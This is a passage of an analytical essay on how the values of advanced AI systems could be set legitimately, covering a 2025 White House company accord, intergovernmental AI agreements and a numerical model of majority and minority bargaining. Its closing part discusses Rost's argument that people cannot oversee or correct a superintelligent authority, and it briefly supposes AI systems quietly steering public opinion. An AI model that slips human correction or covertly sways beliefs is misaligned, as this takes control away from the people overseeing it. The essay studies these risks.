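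This pattern would not surprise Buchanan and Tullock. Neither government can tell whose system will malfunction first, so both may gain from a warning channel, just as adults who both walk and drive may all gain from the same accident rule. The agreements cover dangers that either side might face, but not what the systems should be for, since each government already knows what it wants there.

The White House accord of 29 September comes closer to the subject of values. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, nor did Amazon's founder, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord asks each company for four things:

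- internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as they should;
- a team to check those controls;
- an independent outside auditor;
- a committee of the board to oversee the process.

The accord says that these steps will give the public confidence that "the technology is operating as intended". Each company decides what it intends, and the auditor checks whether the model complied, so the accord is in a sense a procedure for setting AI values. Trump called it "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding". It has no legal force, though it allows that laws might later require the same steps. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to.

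Brennan and Buchanan hold that a promise can bind people without any law, so the six executives may owe it to one another to carry out the audits. It is less clear whether their successors would also be bound. Jensen Huang, who signed as Nvidia's chief executive, resigned within two months.

Neither the dialogue nor the accord divides power or wealth. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, an intergovernmental statement on AI supply chains, opens with a commitment to "mutual prosperity" and states an expectation that economic value will flow through every level of the chain. A country that sells minerals to chip makers may profit, but the trade gives it no say in what goals the finished AI systems serve.

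Other states have more of a voice in other forums. The United Nations held a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, with co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The same month, at a conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South. These forums have not stopped the leading powers from making decisions that affect everyone else. On 16 November the American government announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The aim was to keep Chinese firms from using data centres there, and companies headquartered in America are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

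### Knowing one's values but not one's power

In a hypothetical country of 100 adults, 70 belong to a church that wants AI systems to teach and apply its doctrine, and the other 30 reject the doctrine. One of the 100 will eventually control all the country's AI systems, and each is equally likely to be that person. A result is worth 100 to someone if the systems serve her values throughout and 0 if they serve the other side's. This scale already accounts for aversion to risk.

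| Procedure | Worth to each of the seventy | Worth to each of the thirty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever gains control decides | 70 | 30 | 58 |
| A majority vote decides | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Each group's systems follow its own values | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Everyone is equally uncertain of their future power, which no real convention could expect. Yet all 100 know which side they are on, so they can work out how they would do under each procedure. If they reach no agreement, the controller decides, which is worth 70 to one group and 30 to the other. The thirty will therefore refuse majority rule, which would make them a permanent minority.

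Uncertainty about who will gain power still helps the two groups agree. Both prefer the third procedure to leaving the matter to chance, the seventy by 10 and the thirty by 50. The seventy accept it only because one of the thirty might gain control. If they were certain that one of their own would, they could expect 100 without any agreement and would have no reason to accept 80.

So people who know their values can agree on a value procedure, but they do not agree as impartial choosers would. The seventy would also accept a procedure worth 71 to them and 31 to the thirty, and they might get it if they bargained well. Their numbers give them a strong position even when no one knows who will hold power. As in Buchanan's renegotiation test, the terms people would accept depend on their bargaining positions.

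The third procedure also assumes that each group can tolerate what the other does, but many moral convictions concern other people's conduct. Members of the church may think that outsiders are leading children to damnation, and outsiders may think that the church is abusing its children. Suppose that living alongside what each regards as a grave wrong cuts the value of the third procedure from 80 to 60 for everyone. Leaving things to chance is worth 30 to the thirty and 70 to the seventy, so the thirty still prefer the procedure but the seventy now refuse it.

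If wellbeing could pass from one person to another without loss, the thirty could still secure an agreement. They could give up 24 each, a total of 720, which would raise each of the seventy from 60 to a little over 70. Each of the thirty would keep 36, more than the 30 she could otherwise expect. Everyone would have consented, and the minority would be giving up wellbeing so that the majority would leave it alone. A member of the minority could reasonably say that she agreed because she was outnumbered, and that her agreement does not make the terms fair.

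Harsanyi's chooser, who does not know which group she belongs to, would now prefer majority rule because its average of 70 is higher than 60. A maximin chooser would pick the third procedure because its worst result is 60, compared with 0 or 30 for the others. Rawls's parties also protect equal liberty of conscience. An imagined veil that hides people's values can therefore lead to more than one answer, and the losers could object that nobody in the country was ever behind the veil.

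Real institutions seldom vote as a single body, and how they count votes can decide the result. Suppose the 100 people live in three provinces.

| Province | Church members | Others | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 58 | 2 | Church |
| East | 6 | 19 | Others |
| South | 6 | 9 | Others |
| Total | 70 | 30 | |

The church wins a vote of individuals by 70 to 30 but loses a vote of provinces by two to one, so each side can tell which system to support without knowing anything about future power. Similarly, governments and companies proposing a global procedure for choosing AI values could usually forecast whether counting people, states or shares of computing power would suit their convictions.

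Postponing the choice does not avoid this problem. Suppose that the executives who run the systems today all come from the thirty, that no one else can take control in the next twenty years, and that those years account for half of what everyone cares about. Two rules could both postpone the choice for those twenty years and still give different results. If the rule then requires a popular vote, which the seventy will win, each side can expect 50. If the rule lets whoever runs the systems at that time choose, and the same group is still in charge, the thirty get 100 and the seventy get 0.

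Forethought suggests a partial remedy. Early deals could cover only who owns future resources, not how the owners will use them, so that people can divide power without agreeing about values. But Forethought also considers restricting uses that others see as major harms or wrongs. In the example, that restriction would reopen the whole dispute, because the two groups disagree about what counts as a major wrong. Without the restriction, the rule protects adults in each group but does little for a child who would rather have been born into the other.

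Groups could also trade political influence, each giving way on the questions it cares about less. Forethought raises this possibility for resources that nobody can own. Legislators already exchange votes, and American law in effect lets ordinary voters do the same. But this works only if the weaker side's votes matter, and under majority rule the seventy gain nothing by trading with people whose votes they don't need.

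### Acting early or waiting

Supporters of an early rule can use Forethought's argument for early deals. While control is uncertain, each of the seventy gains by accepting the third procedure in its original form, but once one of their own has won, they have no reason to accept it.

Delay may also change what people believe. If most of a country relies on a handful of systems for advice, and those systems quietly favour one view of how to live, a vote held twenty years later will partly reflect the systems' influence. Supporters of early action can also argue that an early rule could just stop anyone from making a choice that others can't undo, without settling which values are right. Writing such a rule requires much less knowledge of the future than writing a moral code.

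People who would rather wait can ask who would write the early rule. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed, in the Treaty of Tordesillas, to divide the lands they were discovering along a line in the Atlantic. Neither had mapped what lay on either side, so neither knew what it would get, and the treaty probably spared them some fighting. But they did not consult the people who lived there, and France, England and the Netherlands later ignored the line.

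An agreement between Washington and Beijing about the values of advanced AI would have the same weakness. The two governments might not know which of them would come out ahead, but they would know that nearly all other states would not. Americans and Chinese would have had little say in the agreement, and a Buddhist in Thailand or a Pentecostal in Brazil would have had none. Early rule-makers may also be mistaken about morality in ways they cannot yet see, as Forethought accepts.

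A defender of early action can reply that outsiders will be no better represented if everyone waits, and that two powers restraining each other are safer for outsiders than one unrestrained power. This seems right as far as it goes. A Brazilian might sensibly hope that the two powers reach a deal, and she might do better under it than if either won.

If the Brazilian is better off under the deal, she has a reason to prefer it, but its supporters still need to explain why it binds her. Holcombe's weak man is also better off paying the strong one, and he still hasn't agreed to be ruled. The danger in an early agreement is that the leaders will use it to answer later objections, telling the Brazilian that everyone accepted the rule when nobody knew who would gain. She could reply that only two governments accepted it, and that they already knew a good deal about who would gain.

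Uncertainty about who will hold power is a reason to set early limits on what any winner may do, since each possible winner could also lose. It is a much weaker reason to decide early whose morality should prevail, because the parties already know their own moral views. Even the limits would bind the leaders who set them more securely than they would bind people who had no part in setting them.

### Rules that end, change or let people leave

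How far a procedure for setting AI values can bind objectors also depends on what they can do about it later. The table applies the contract argument to four designs, assuming each was adopted honestly and its first terms were tolerable.

| Design | Someone who agreed | Someone who refused | Someone never asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable | Weak claim, especially if her convictions change | No claim from consent | No claim from consent, and no later chance to be heard |
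| Expires on a fixed date | Strong claim until the date | Needs another reason, but for a limited time | May join the next decision if she is an adult by then |
| Amendable by a supermajority | Strong claim, including to later amendments | Needs another reason, and a permanent minority may never win | May vote on amendments once she is of age |
| Veto or exit | Strong claim while she stays | Need not be bound if he can block the rule or leave | Little help to children or the unborn |

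An irrevocable rule about values is hard to defend even against a person who voted for it. Marta's accident made her poorer but left her the same sort of person. Suppose one of the seventy votes for a permanent rule that every member's assistant shall apply church doctrine, and ten years later she loses her faith. Her neighbours can point to her vote. But she would have promised to keep living by convictions she might lose, and many countries would refuse to enforce a vow never to change religion. Simmons's condition that an agreement's content be acceptable may well rule out such a promise too.

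An expiry date limits how long a bad rule can do harm. The American Constitution of 1787 forbade any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. The people who suffered most from this clause had no vote on it. The clause expired on schedule, and a ban took effect on January 1, 1808. The Constitution's guarantee of equal representation for states in the Senate has no expiry date and is still in force.

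Jefferson's proposal that laws should lapse is harder to apply to AI systems. People are free of a law once it lapses, but AI systems keep running on the same principles after the procedure for setting their values lapses. Their operators also become free to change those principles. An expiring rule therefore has to name a fallback, such as shutting the systems down or returning them to a limited set of functions. Unless the operators would dislike the fallback, they can gain by letting talks on a new rule fail.

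The thirty might still accept an expiring rule. Suppose that each group's systems follow its own values for twenty years, that these years count for half of what anyone cares about, and that the seventy then take over completely. Each of the thirty gets 80 for the first half and 0 for the second, an average of 40, which is better than the 30 she could expect with no agreement.

If the rule can be amended by supermajority, how long the third procedure protects the thirty depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of two thirds, the seventy can abolish the procedure whenever they like. With three quarters, they need five of the others, so the thirty are protected until a few of them convert or emigrate. Whoever runs the systems that everybody consults may be well placed to persuade a few people. The higher threshold also makes mistakes harder to correct, whichever side made them. Someone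 who voted for the rule has also accepted later amendments, just as a tennis player accepts that the sport's governing body may raise the net.

A veto gives a refuser the most power, but it protects him only if blocking a decision leaves him in a tolerable position. If the systems already follow the church's doctrine and nothing can change without unanimity, any church member can veto releasing the minority from it. Brennan and Buchanan faced the same problem with land reform. A veto is more useful to the minority if the systems must stay out of disputed questions until all sides agree, though that leaves the church without a service it badly wants.

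Leaving avoids the problem if the thirty can take some systems with them and live apart. But nobody can leave if the world has only one capable system, or if a single power controls them all. Two rival powers would give a small state some choice, but perhaps only between two sets of values that it dislikes. To run its own systems, the state would need chips, and the November licensing rule shows that another government can decide whether it gets them. Children born after a group leaves will have chosen neither the new community nor the old one.

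All these arrangements assume that people can understand a system well enough to judge it and can still change it. Rost argues that most theories of legitimate authority make a similar assumption, that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Parliaments let central banks and courts make binding decisions because they can follow what those bodies do and take the power back. Rost tests a superintelligent authority with a limited mandate against six requirements, including accountability and the ability to correct mistakes, and finds that it would fail four. Better institutions might fix two of the failures, which concern keeping the authority within its limits and keeping the arrangement working under stress. Rost thinks political theory has no adequate answer to the other two. Citizens may be unable to follow the authority's reasons, and they may have no effective way to contest its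 power, however kindly it behaves.

This matters whenever an AI interprets the founding agreement, for example when a future model decides whether to void a deal. Somebody who loses under an ordinary constitution can read the judgement against her and argue that the court broke the rules she accepted. If she can't follow an AI's reasoning, she can't tell whether it applied those rules or departed from them, and her promise to obey the rules doesn't obviously bind her if it departed from them. She might rely on the system's record, as people do with a good doctor, but Rost points out that she would also need to be able to assess that record independently.

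Rost also warns that safeguards that work separately in ordinary government would start to fail together, because auditors, courts and legislatures would all rely on the same ability to oversee the system. He requires that a power of correction not demand abilities its holders lack. A three-quarters vote to change an AI's values fails that condition if the voters need the AI to tell them what the change would do.
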